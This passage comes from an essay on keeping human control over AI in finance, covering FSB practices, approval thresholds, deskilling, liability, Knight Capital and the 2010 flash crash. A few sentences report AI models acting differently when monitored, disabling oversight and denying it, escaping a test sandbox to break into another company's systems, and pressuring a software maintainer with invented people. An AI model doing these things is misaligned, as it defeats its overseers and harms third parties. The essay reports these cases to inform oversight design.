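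According to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an AI agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake in any of them, and people can't realistically monitor those steps in real time once a firm has many agents. The FSB suggests that another AI system may have to do some of the monitoring.

### Understanding

Every layer depends to some extent on people understanding the program. They need to know what to test for and which results should worry them. Brunnermeier offers a definition of understanding that is useful here because it doesn't demand complete knowledge. Someone understands a phenomenon, relative to a question, if learning more about its inner workings would not change the answer by an amount that matters. Let $M$ be the person's picture of the phenomenon and $M'$ any correct, more detailed version of it. The person understands if

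$$\lVert a(M,i)-a(M',i)\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

for every change of circumstances $i$ that the question covers, where $a$ is the answer and $\varepsilon$ is the error that the person can tolerate.

A lender can understand its model for one purpose but not for another. Past results may let it predict, to within half a percentage point, what share of borrowers will default if it lowers the cut-off slightly, even if nobody knows what each variable in the model does. But predictions based on the same results may be badly wrong if unemployment doubles.

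Brunnermeier calls understanding asymmetric when one party understands how the other will respond, but the other's best account of the first party systematically misreads it. His example comes from the board game Go. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move was so unconventional that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. At that point, the experts had misjudged a position that the program had valued soundly. Brunnermeier says the asymmetry disappeared once the commentators worked out the logic of the move.

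This is encouraging because it means people may later understand a program that baffles them now. But the commentators had a complete record of the game and fixed rules, and they lost nothing by taking their time. By the time a risk manager works out a program's trading strategy, the program may have already replaced it. Brunnermeier imagines traders' AI systems manoeuvring a central bank into having to rescue them, and the central bankers realising only afterwards, when they would already have paid for the rescue.

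Opacity alone doesn't make understanding asymmetric. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and scientists explained how it works only in 1971, which made no difference to how doctors prescribed it. People could judge it by results because its effects are stable and don't change when people study it. A credit model with fixed weights is much more like aspirin than like AlphaGo, while a trading program that keeps retraining against its rivals is less like aspirin. Two programs that can't read each other don't have asymmetric understanding either, because neither understands the other.

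Brunnermeier's definition also fits his central bank better than it fits the firm in the trading example. He is mainly concerned with people facing someone else's AI, whereas a firm can inspect, slow down and experiment on its own program. The firm's oversight would suffer from asymmetric understanding only if the program anticipated its overseers, which no ordinary market-making program does. Language models might, and in experiments some have changed their behaviour in response to cues that they were being monitored, or tried to disable the oversight and then denied it. Researchers designed those experiments to provoke such behaviour, so the results provide little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

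Explanations from an automated system give reviewers limited help. A lender can find out which facts influenced a rejected applicant's score, or what change would have altered the result, without learning how the model combined those facts. A language model can write out reasons for a decision, but Brunnermeier points out that those reasons are another output of the model and may not describe the computation that produced the decision. A reviewer who reads a fluent explanation could easily become more confident without being better informed.

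### What tests and limits can miss

A program can pass its tests while pursuing the wrong goal. Brunnermeier gives the example of a system trained to maximise risk-adjusted returns on data from decades of falling interest rates. Long-term bonds gain value when rates fall, so holding them worked well throughout the training period, and the system may simply have learned to hold them. It would do very well in any test on data from the same decades, but it would keep buying long-term bonds when rates started to rise.

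In this case the tests could not save the firm, but the loss limit would. The example is hypothetical, but it is a good argument for setting limits that don't depend on any theory of why the program has done well so far.

Limits are harder to enforce on an AI agent than on the market-making program, which can only send orders, all of which go through the checking program. An agent with access to other software has many more ways to act. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that models in a cybersecurity test had exploited an unknown flaw to reach the open internet, although the testers had meant to block access, and had broken into some of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an Anthropic model tried to insert malicious code into a public software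 project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

Both tests ran with some of the usual safeguards switched off or reduced, and neither involved money. But they show that a capable agent may treat a boundary as just another obstacle to its goal. The FSB's draft therefore recommends giving agents only the permissions their tasks require, and in some cases keeping them away from payment systems so that a person has to carry out the transaction.

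Many firms rent their models, and the FSB warns that a supplier may change the underlying model without adequate notice. A firm's tests might then apply to a model it no longer uses.

### Attention

A firm that can't trust limits alone can require a person to approve important actions. Brunnermeier describes how hard it is to decide which ones. A program that needs approval too rarely acts unchecked when it matters most, but people who are asked too often start to approve everything without thinking.

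Suppose a bank's agents make 480 payments a day above 1,000 pounds, of which 48 are above 10,000 and 4 are above 100,000. One employee has eight hours a day to approve them:

| Approval needed above | Payments to review | Time for each | Payments over £1,000 that nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 480 | 1 minute | 0 |
| £10,000 | 48 | 10 minutes | 432 |
| £100,000 | 4 | 2 hours | 476 |

The middle row leaves 432 payments unseen, and an agent that gets its work done faster with small payments may start splitting large ones. The bank could hire nine more people and spend ten minutes on every payment, but that would use up much of the money it hoped to save by using agents.

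Attention may also lapse when reviewers have plenty of time. If one payment in 2,000 contains a serious mistake, an employee who reviews 48 a day will see one about every 42 working days. If a better model makes mistakes ten times rarer, the employee will wait well over a year for the next one. Probably no one reads the 20,000th payment as carefully as the first. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior chooses to check less because the subordinate has become so good, but an employee who fully intends to check may also end up checking less.

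Human review can become the slowest part of an automated process, as one of the FSB's examples shows. An insurer receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment of a client. Its underwriters used to take one to three business days on each. An AI system now drafts the assessment for them to review, and the turnaround is about 45 seconds. If that includes the review, the underwriters can't be reading much. If it doesn't, the review causes nearly all the remaining delay, and a manager who wants faster answers has an incentive to shorten the review.

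Brunnermeier also raises the deeper problem that approval requires understanding. If nobody can tell why the program proposed a payment, the person who approves it is guessing, however much time the bank allows. Their approval then determines who is to blame but gives nobody control. This seems too pessimistic for payments, since an employee can often check an invoice or phone the customer without knowing anything about the program. The argument applies much better to a trade whose only justification is the model's forecast.

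### What people do with the power to override

The evidence from lending is fairly favourable to human discretion, both in Chen and colleagues' study and in the randomised experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta, in which some lenders could adjust a credit model's recommendation. Studies outside finance are less favourable. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and who can reject an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges made less accurate decisions than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent were more accurate than the algorithm. An employer could in principle let only people like them override an algorithm, but it would need a long record of outcomes to identify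 them.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. The experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so the systems are out of date, but the pattern implies that as a model comes to outperform a firm's staff, their overrides are likely to go from improving results to making them worse. The firm then has a commercial reason to restrict overrides, even though they are one of the ways people keep control.

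Oversight is thus more secure when people don't have to justify it decision by decision. A cap on total lending is worth keeping even if the model judges applicants better than every loan officer, because the cap limits the lender's losses in the rare case where the model is badly wrong about all of them.

A small power to override a model can also make people more willing to rely on it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast students' test scores and let them choose whether to use an imperfect statistical model. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even only very slightly, and they made better forecasts as a result. This is a concern for human control, however, because a token right to intervene may be enough to make people comfortable with a decision that is almost entirely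 the model's.

Gondauri and Batiashvili note that comparable worldwide data on human override don't yet exist. Without data on how often financial firms' staff override their models and what happens when they do, a bank's statement that its staff can override a model is weak evidence that they, rather than the model, determine the bank's decisions.

### Misplaced reliance

Magnuson (2020), in *Artificial Financial Intelligence*, argues that the main danger of AI in finance is worsening human error, rather than surpassing human intelligence. He opens with a scene from a novel in which a machine recommends changes to make people happier. Its recommendations for one man are to eat tangerines, work in morning light and amputate the tip of his right index finger. The technician reassures him that the machine has a 99.97 per cent approval rating.

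Some of the most accurate models are also the hardest to explain, so a manager who sees a model's impressive record but not the reasons for its results has little basis for challenging them. Magnuson expects such managers to give the results more weight than they deserve, partly because of ordinary biases such as the tendency to follow others. He adds that models trained on past data will repeat the flaws in those data, and that small errors can spread when firms all try to predict one another.

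Magnuson presents this as a contrarian alternative to fears about superhuman machines, but it is a version of P3 that doesn't require such machines. People who defer to a mediocre model lose real authority over the decision just as surely as people who defer to a brilliant one, and they benefit less from deferring. The authority they lose need not pass to anyone, least of all to a model that is simply wrong.

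His prediction also needs qualifying, because people sometimes rely on algorithms too little. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did, and so did many of the car lender's underwriters when they approved risky loans that its program would have refused. Whether people rely on a model too much or too little probably depends on their incentives. An underwriter who gains from closing a deal has a reason to overrule a model that would reject it, while an employee who fears blame has a reason to follow the model. Magnuson proposes that regulators get better information about how firms use these models, including through more intrusive inspections, which would at least show which mistake a firm is making.

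### Skill

Shutting a system off is much easier if somebody can still do its work. Brunnermeier compares the risk of losing that ability to the effect of satellite navigation on map-reading. Paper maps are now hard to buy, and people have become worse at finding their way without help. His financial example is cash. As people pay electronically, cash machines, depots and delivery networks disappear, and nobody can rebuild them quickly. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, card payments failed and only cash worked.

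Some direct evidence from medicine suggests that skill can fade quickly. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system to help doctors spot growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the system, doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The clinics didn't assign patients at random, so some other change may explain the drop, and detecting growths on a screen is a different skill from judging a borrower.

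The Chinese lender that brought back its loan officers is a counterexample. Presumably it could find capable people because the skill had survived elsewhere in the industry. If every lender had automated at once and stayed automated for twenty years, a lender that reversed course would have had no skilled loan officers to hire.

A lender could guard against this cheaply by sending a random 5 per cent of applications to human underwriters, which would keep them in practice and provide a continuous comparison with the model. If the profit gap were 2.7 points, as in the American car lender's experiment, this would reduce average profit by about 0.14 percentage points, before counting the underwriters' pay. Brunnermeier similarly proposes a separate market venue for slower human trading, to preserve expertise.

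A trading firm's staff need to be able to sell a large holding by hand on a bad day, but they will seldom practise this if a program does all the selling. The firm doesn't need to preserve the skill of trading in millionths of a second, because nobody ever had it. It is harder to say whether a whole market could manage without its programs.

### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The FSB's June draft addresses many of these weaknesses. It lists human oversight among 12 practices for financial firms and says that overseers need enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It also identifies misconceptions that undermine effective oversight, including the belief that human involvement ensures it.

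The draft allows for several degrees of supervision. A person might approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim, or step in only when the system reports low confidence. A kill switch can shut a system off at once or gradually return its work to people. Staff who monitor a system after launch should not be the ones who designed it.

For AI agents, the FSB suggests that firms:

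- give each agent its own identifier and keep records of its transactions;
- define which actions it may never take, and which need a person's approval;
- require approval, perhaps from two people, for transactions above a certain value;
- restrict its contact with other systems and agents until it has proved safe;
- investigate when reviewers approve everything, or override so often that the agent seems to be pursuing the wrong aims.

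The draft also proposed that firms adapt their personnel procedures to agents and treat the agents as "synthetic employees". This has some appeal because firms already know how to give a new recruit limited powers and extend them with experience. But many controls on employees work because employees have something to lose. Brunnermeier observes that a trader who breaks a limit risks dismissal or prosecution, and that an AI system has no such incentives. An agent's good record may also predict its future conduct less reliably than a person's would, because a supplier can replace the model overnight.

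The FSB dropped the phrase from its final version, published on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should instead recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also warns that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. Firms therefore need to review an agent's permissions whenever its tools change, even if it has caused no problems so far.

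The final version also calls for clear, risk-based triggers for human approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the intensity of oversight would depend on how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable each use is. This improves on a threshold based on value alone, because it could flag a 900-pound payment to an unknown account, which may deserve more attention than a 50,000-pound payment to a regular supplier. But with thousands of payments a day, another program will usually have to estimate the risk of each one.

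None of these practices is binding. The FSB described its June draft as a menu of practices rather than an international standard, so a firm that finds careful review too expensive can choose a lighter form if its own country's rules allow it. The FSB also accepts that machines may do most of the monitoring of agents, but insists that firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability". When nobody can follow what an agent is doing, that accountability can protect people only if the prospect of penalties makes firms more cautious about delegating.

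## Whether accountability limits delegation

Accountability means that a person or firm has to explain a decision and bear the penalty or loss if it was wrong. The startup founder who debated Kaj Sotala in the 2016 forum exchange thought this would stop firms from handing important decisions to AI. He wrote that his company had raised over 75 million dollars and that he had seen how investors and senior managers treat risk. In his view, firms automate a job when somebody else pays for the mistakes, or when they have already made the job so simple that a failed machine is cheap to replace, as with flipping burgers. He argued that corporate strategy meets neither condition, because a company can lose hundreds of millions if a program picks the wrong product, and nobody knows until the product has flopped.

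The directors would then be personally responsible for the loss, because they have a legal duty to the shareholders. Their insurers might refuse to pay, arguing that management had deliberately removed itself from the decision. The founder said that people in this position are terrified of additional risk. He expected them to take advice from AI but keep making the decisions themselves.

Ten years later, this forecast looks fairly accurate for British financial firms, which mostly use AI agents to support people's decisions. But Sotala pointed out even then that trading firms already trusted software with enormous sums, and that one of them, Knight Capital, had lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour. He added that human strategists make expensive mistakes too. A company could also treat an AI system like a junior employee, supervising it closely at first and giving it more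 responsibility as it proved reliable. He doubted that shareholders and insurers would necessarily call that irresponsible.

Another participant, who knew something about trading systems, replied that people watch these systems carefully and that separate risk systems limit them. If a model goes wrong, he said, someone examines and changes it. Sotala answered that if the risk systems are also software, the overall situation is much the same.

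The founder's argument also has a gap that none of them mentioned. Accountability begins with a loss, but the argument of P1 to P4 doesn't depend on one. If a program makes money every year, no shareholder sues and no insurer objects, yet the managers may still lose their real authority over its decisions.

### Knight Capital

The fullest account of the accident is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. In 2012 Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues.

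On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The programmers reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg to switch on the new code.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. If anyone switched it on again, it would keep sending orders indefinitely.

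Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but one of them missed the last of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

Between about 8.01 and the market's opening at 9.30 on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

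When trading began, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Over the next 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It was left with about 3.5 billion dollars of shares it didn't want, and it owed about 3.15 billion dollars of others that it had sold but didn't own. In 37 of the companies, the share price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

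Senior staff saw the positions building as soon as the market opened. The unwanted shares were going into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Its main monitoring program showed positions without their limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these came from.

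Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, and its technicians looked for the fault while the router was still sending orders. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

Knight lost more than 460 million dollars. Early reports, such as Bloomberg News' *Knight Capital Ducks Insolvency With $400 Million Investment*, put the loss at 440 million. Its shares fell by about three-quarters in two days. In a notice to investors, Knight Capital Group (2012) said the loss had frightened off customers and trading partners and set off a liquidity crisis that could have closed the firm. On 6 August six investors agreed to put in 400 million dollars. They got a 73 per cent stake at about 1.50 dollars a share, according to HousingWire's *Knight Capital rises investors rescue brokerage through $400 million stock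 sale*.

The SEC (2013) announced the penalty 14 months later. Knight agreed to pay 12 million dollars, about 2.6 per cent of what it had already lost, and to hire an independent consultant. The order was against the firm alone, and Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

This was about as fast and severe as market discipline gets, since the existing owners gave up nearly three-quarters of the company within a week. But they had been exposed to such a loss all along, and that had not made the firm careful. Knight had not taken a calculated gamble either. If a second technician's check had cost 1,000 dollars, it would have been worth making even to remove a one-in-460,000 chance of losing 460 million. The prospect of a loss can deter only people who have thought of it, and Knight's compliance reviews had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. They had only listed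 the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked.

Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether others could send mistaken orders. It also knew how to install automatic loss limits, because it had them on some strategies in another part of the business.

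A federal rule required Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, to certify each year that the firm's controls complied with it. The statement he signed in March 2012 said only that Knight had "processes" to comply. According to the SEC, he didn't notice the difference and believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements for him, and they also believed that the firm complied.

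The accident counts against both sides of the forum exchange. SMARS was not AI, so it is weak evidence of how managers would treat a system they regarded as a risky novelty. On the other hand, people were watching it and engineers could read and change its ordinary code, but the changes they made worsened the problem.

The rescue also suggests that the market can punish a firm for careless automation without reducing delegation in general. One of the six investors was Getco, another automated trading firm, which merged with Knight the following July.

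### What a firm weighs

Suppose a firm does foresee the danger. If it cares only about its own average profit, it will delegate a decision when

$$G > p \times \min(L, K)$$

where $G$ is the yearly gain from delegating, $p$ is the yearly chance of a disaster, $L$ is the size of the loss and $K$ is the firm's equity, meaning the owners' money in the business. The smaller of $L$ and $K$ appears because of limited liability. Shareholders can lose everything they have put in, but the law doesn't make them pay the firm's remaining debts.

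Suppose delegating to a program would earn a firm an extra 2 million dollars a year, with a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing 500 million. The expected loss is 5 million a year, so society would be 3 million a year better off without the program. But if the firm has only 100 million of equity, its owners' expected loss is 1 million a year. They delegate, for an expected gain of 1 million a year, while lenders, customers or taxpayers bear the other 4 million of expected losses.

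Capital rules and compulsory insurance can change the answer. The figures below are in millions of dollars a year:

| Arrangement | Gain | Owners' expected loss | Insurance premium | Result for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity of 100 million | 2 | 1 | 0 | +1, so they delegate |
| Equity of 300 million | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1, so they don't |
| Equity of 100 million, with insurance for the other 400 million | 2 | 1 | 4 | −3, so they don't |

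The break-even point is 200 million dollars of equity. A regulator therefore needn't make the firm hold enough equity to cover the whole loss, though it needs a rough idea of $p$. The premium discourages delegation only if it depends on whether the firm delegates. If the insurer can't tell and charges everyone the same, the premium gives the firm no reason not to delegate. The insurance also has to be compulsory, because it mainly protects other people and the owners would rather not buy it. An insurer's refusal to cover the program, which the founder saw as a deterrent, would not deter this firm if it could operate without insurance.

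The firm's lenders could in principle do the insurer's job. If they knew about the program, they would want about 4 million dollars a year in extra interest for the losses they might bear, and the owners would decide against the program. Lenders have much less reason to ask for that interest if they expect a government to rescue the firm. Brunnermeier argues that a promise never to rescue firms isn't credible, because officials must decide quickly and can't easily tell whether a firm is insolvent or only short of cash. He notes that central banks intervened in 2008 and again when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023.

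Making managers personally liable is another possibility, but the sums have to be large. If a manager's bonus is 5 per cent of the gain, she gets 100,000 dollars a year for delegating. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, only a personal loss of more than 10 million dollars would outweigh that bonus. Few managers have that much to lose, although a ruined career could account for a good part of it. A very cautious manager might instead reject a program whose benefits clearly exceed its risks.

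All this assumes that somebody knows $p$, and Sotala's comparison with a junior employee is weak on this point. A program with a 1 per cent yearly chance of disaster has about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one for ten years, compared with 99 per cent for a program ten times safer. A firm can therefore learn very little from ten clean years about which program it has, and may well give more authority to the dangerous one. Extending trust gradually works much better when mistakes are frequent and small, as with bad car loans.

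Limited liability does not explain Knight's trading loss, because the firm survived and its owners paid for nearly all of it. Knight had behaved as if $p$ in the formula were zero.

### Who answers in law

No financial regulator accepts as a defence that a program committed the violation. The rules differ on who is held responsible and what that person must have done.

Knight broke the US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010 and which is still in force. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, or if it looks like a mistake because of its price, its size or its duplication of other orders. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. The rule does not regulate how a trading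 program reaches its decisions, so it applies equally well to a program that nobody understands. It had applied to Knight for about a year before the accident, but it left the firm to judge its own compliance.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, telling banks to have each important model validated by people who hadn't built it and who had the skill and standing to get it changed. In April 2026, the agencies replaced it with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks therefore have the least specific instructions for the newest systems, which people find hardest to check. Both versions are guidance, so ignoring them is not in itself an offence.

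Britain focuses on holding individual managers accountable. Under its senior managers regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime has no separate post for AI, so responsibility for a credit model falls on whoever is in charge of lending or technology. In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed to cut the regime's administrative burden, but it remains in force.

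Regulators have used these powers after a computer failure. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, 81,620 pounds over the bank's disastrous move to a new computer system in 2018. A manager with a 1 per cent chance of that fine each year would face an expected loss of about 816 pounds a year, which is very small compared with most senior bankers' bonuses. Damage to the manager's career is probably a stronger deterrent.

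The European Union's AI Act treats programs that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. A lender will have to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee such a program, and rejected applicants will be able to ask for an explanation of its role in the decision. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

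An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already restricts significant decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered who had real authority over the decision, not just formal authority.

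Contract law raises a different problem, because some of its rules depend on what a party knew, and two programs can make a contract without any person knowing at the time. The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update its own market-making program, which stopped posting new orders. With very few orders left on the exchange, B2C2's program used a price its programmer had set for such conditions, 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, which was about 250 times the going rate. Quoine's software was meanwhile forcing other customers to buy ether to cover their debts, and they bought it at that price.

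Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under the law of mistake, Quoine had to show that B2C2 knew the buyers were trading by mistake. No one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had included the extreme price as a precaution and did not know that buyers would accept it only by mistake, so the majority found that the reversal was a breach of contract. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He argued that the court should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and that such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

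The majority's test fits programs like B2C2's, which do exactly what their programmers wrote. It would be much harder to apply to a model that had learned its pricing from data, because nobody would have chosen the price and the programmer's state of mind would explain very little. The trial judge left open how the law should treat such systems. The decision binds only Singapore's courts, although courts in other common-law countries may find it persuasive.

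### Approving what nobody understands

In all these cases the law holds a person or company responsible for what a program did, but it is less clear whether they also remain in control. Brunnermeier sees human approval of larger trades as a way to make somebody liable if an AI system goes rogue, as human traders such as Nick Leeson of Barings have done. But he says that when the approver can only guess, "liability is then reinjected without control being restored".

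Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, design a system in which an AI agent can propose a payment but a separate, rule-based program must authorise it. They insist that a named person and a governing body remain responsible for the agent's mandate and its consequences, but they accept that a ledger can record an approval without showing that the approver understood the decision.

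Brunnermeier is right about the single trade, but liability can also affect the earlier choice of whether to delegate. Someone who keeps a tiger has to pay for the harm it does, even if nobody could have predicted the attack, so the owner has a good reason to build a strong cage or keep a dog instead. Similarly, a bank that must pay for any harm its agent does can give the agent a smaller budget, buy a simpler program or leave the work to its staff, all without understanding any particular trade.

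Accountability limits delegation best when liability doesn't depend on fault and falls on someone with the power to decide what to delegate. Under Britain's regime for senior financial managers, liability does depend on fault, because a manager who took reasonable steps is safe. If she can't understand a model, her most reliable protection is to commission reports on it and follow the recommended procedure. The reports help protect her even if they find no faults, though some may find real ones.

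Liability limits delegation even less when it falls on a junior employee. Suppose a bank pays someone an extra 20,000 pounds a year to approve an agent's trades, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that he loses his job over a trade that goes wrong. If losing the job would cost him 500,000 pounds, his expected cost is 5,000 pounds a year, so he should accept. He cannot change the agent's budget or replace the agent. The bank, however, now has somebody to blame, and if that satisfies regulators, it has less reason to be cautious than before.

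Even when liability falls on the right party, it limits a bank's delegation only if the bank has an acceptable alternative to the software. The trading firm that can't afford to shut its program off has no such alternative. Its owners will still pay for losses, but this gives them little influence over what the program does.

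## What happens when many automated systems trade with one another

Every firm in a market could have complete control of its own program, with managers who choose the goal, understand the strategy and can stop the program at little cost. Trading across the market could still produce an outcome that none of the firms wanted, because each program reacts to prices that the others help to set.

### Forced selling

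The simplest case involves no AI. A fund holds $100 of assets, financed with $90 of debt and $10 of equity. Its lenders require it to keep its assets at ten times its equity. If the assets lose 1 per cent of their value, they are worth $99, but the debt is still $90, so equity falls to $9. Ten times $9 is $90, so the fund must sell $9 of assets and use the money to repay debt. In general, a fund that holds $\lambda$ dollars of assets for each dollar of equity must sell $\lambda - 1$ dollars of assets for every dollar it loses.

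If many funds hold the same assets under the same rule, they all sell at once. Their selling lowers the price, which causes new losses and more selling. The total damage from a 1 per cent shock depends on how easily other buyers absorb the sales:

| Price fall when every fund sells $1 | Total price fall | Equity left of each fund's $10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $9.00 |
| 0.05% | 1.7% | $8.34 |
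| 0.2% | 15% | $1.44 |

In the last row, the first round of selling lowers the price by 1.8 per cent, more than the original shock, and the next two rounds are larger still. The spiral ends only because the funds have little left to sell.

None of these funds has lost control of its program. The rule is one line long, and people chose it because a fund with less equity can't safely carry as much debt. A supervisor who inspected the funds one by one would find them all obeying their limits. In *Financial Stability in Focus*, the Bank of England expects firms' own risk management and the supervision of individual firms to help with the risks of AI in banks' own decisions, but neither would necessarily catch this problem.

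Forced selling is common. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) cites market intelligence that hedge funds reducing their debts helped push up the interest rate on French government bonds. The effects on other markets were limited, as in the middle row of the table. The Bank does not attribute the selling to AI.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of trading programs moving a market in a way nobody wanted is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, which lasted about half an hour. The main account is a September 2010 joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets.

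US share prices had been falling all day on worries about Greek government debt. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 index), worth about 4.1 billion dollars, to protect itself against a further fall in shares. It used an execution program set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours, when the company combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time.

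High-frequency traders bought the first contracts. They rarely hold much for long, so they soon began to sell, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The execution program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. Heavy trading normally means that a market can absorb a large sale, but much of this volume came from traders reselling the same contracts.

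Between 2.41 and 2.45 the price of the futures fell by more than 5 per cent, and offers to buy them shrank to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which pushed down share prices in New York too. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

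The disruption was worse in individual shares. Many firms had set their programs to stop trading after unusually large price movements so that people could check the data. So many programs stopped at once that some orders could be filled only against "stub quotes", which are offers at absurd prices, such as one cent or 100,000 dollars, that market makers posted only to satisfy a formal duty to quote. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes before. By about 3 p.m. most shares were back near their earlier prices, and the exchanges later cancelled the extreme trades. The main indices closed about 3 per cent down.

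People still disagree about the cause. The Chicago exchange objected that the mutual fund company's sale was a small part of the day's volume and that more than half of it took place while prices were rising. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with using a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, but he had switched the program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall, so his orders can hardly explain all of it.

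In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun compared trading in the futures that day with trading on the three days before. They found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. If so, the crash resulted from their programs trading as usual, not from a malfunction.

The crash is good evidence that people can lose control of a market even when each program follows its instructions, though in this case they lost it only briefly. A simple rule interrupted the crash, people undid the worst trades, and a person had chosen the careless instruction that probably did the most to start it.

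### Whether programs would act alike

Forced selling is dangerous because the funds hold the same assets and follow the same rule. If programs differed enough, some would buy what others were selling. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024) doubts that they would differ enough. Hall, a former trader, spoke as a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole.

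Hall imagines a neural network called Val, which estimates what assets are worth and trades when prices differ from its estimates. If Val outperforms human traders, investors move their money to it and those traders leave the market. He saw this happen in the trading of economic announcements. Early in his career, he would prepare several trades before the US employment figures came out and rush to send the right one. Now no sensible person thinks they can win that race.

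Val would make prices more accurate in good times. But Hall thinks some of the variety in human markets comes from human limitations, because no trader can read everything and each reads something different. Once firms agreed on the best design for a network and it could take in all available data, investors would have no reason to pay for an alternative. Hall calls this an intuition, and adds that new AI models might well increase variety at first.

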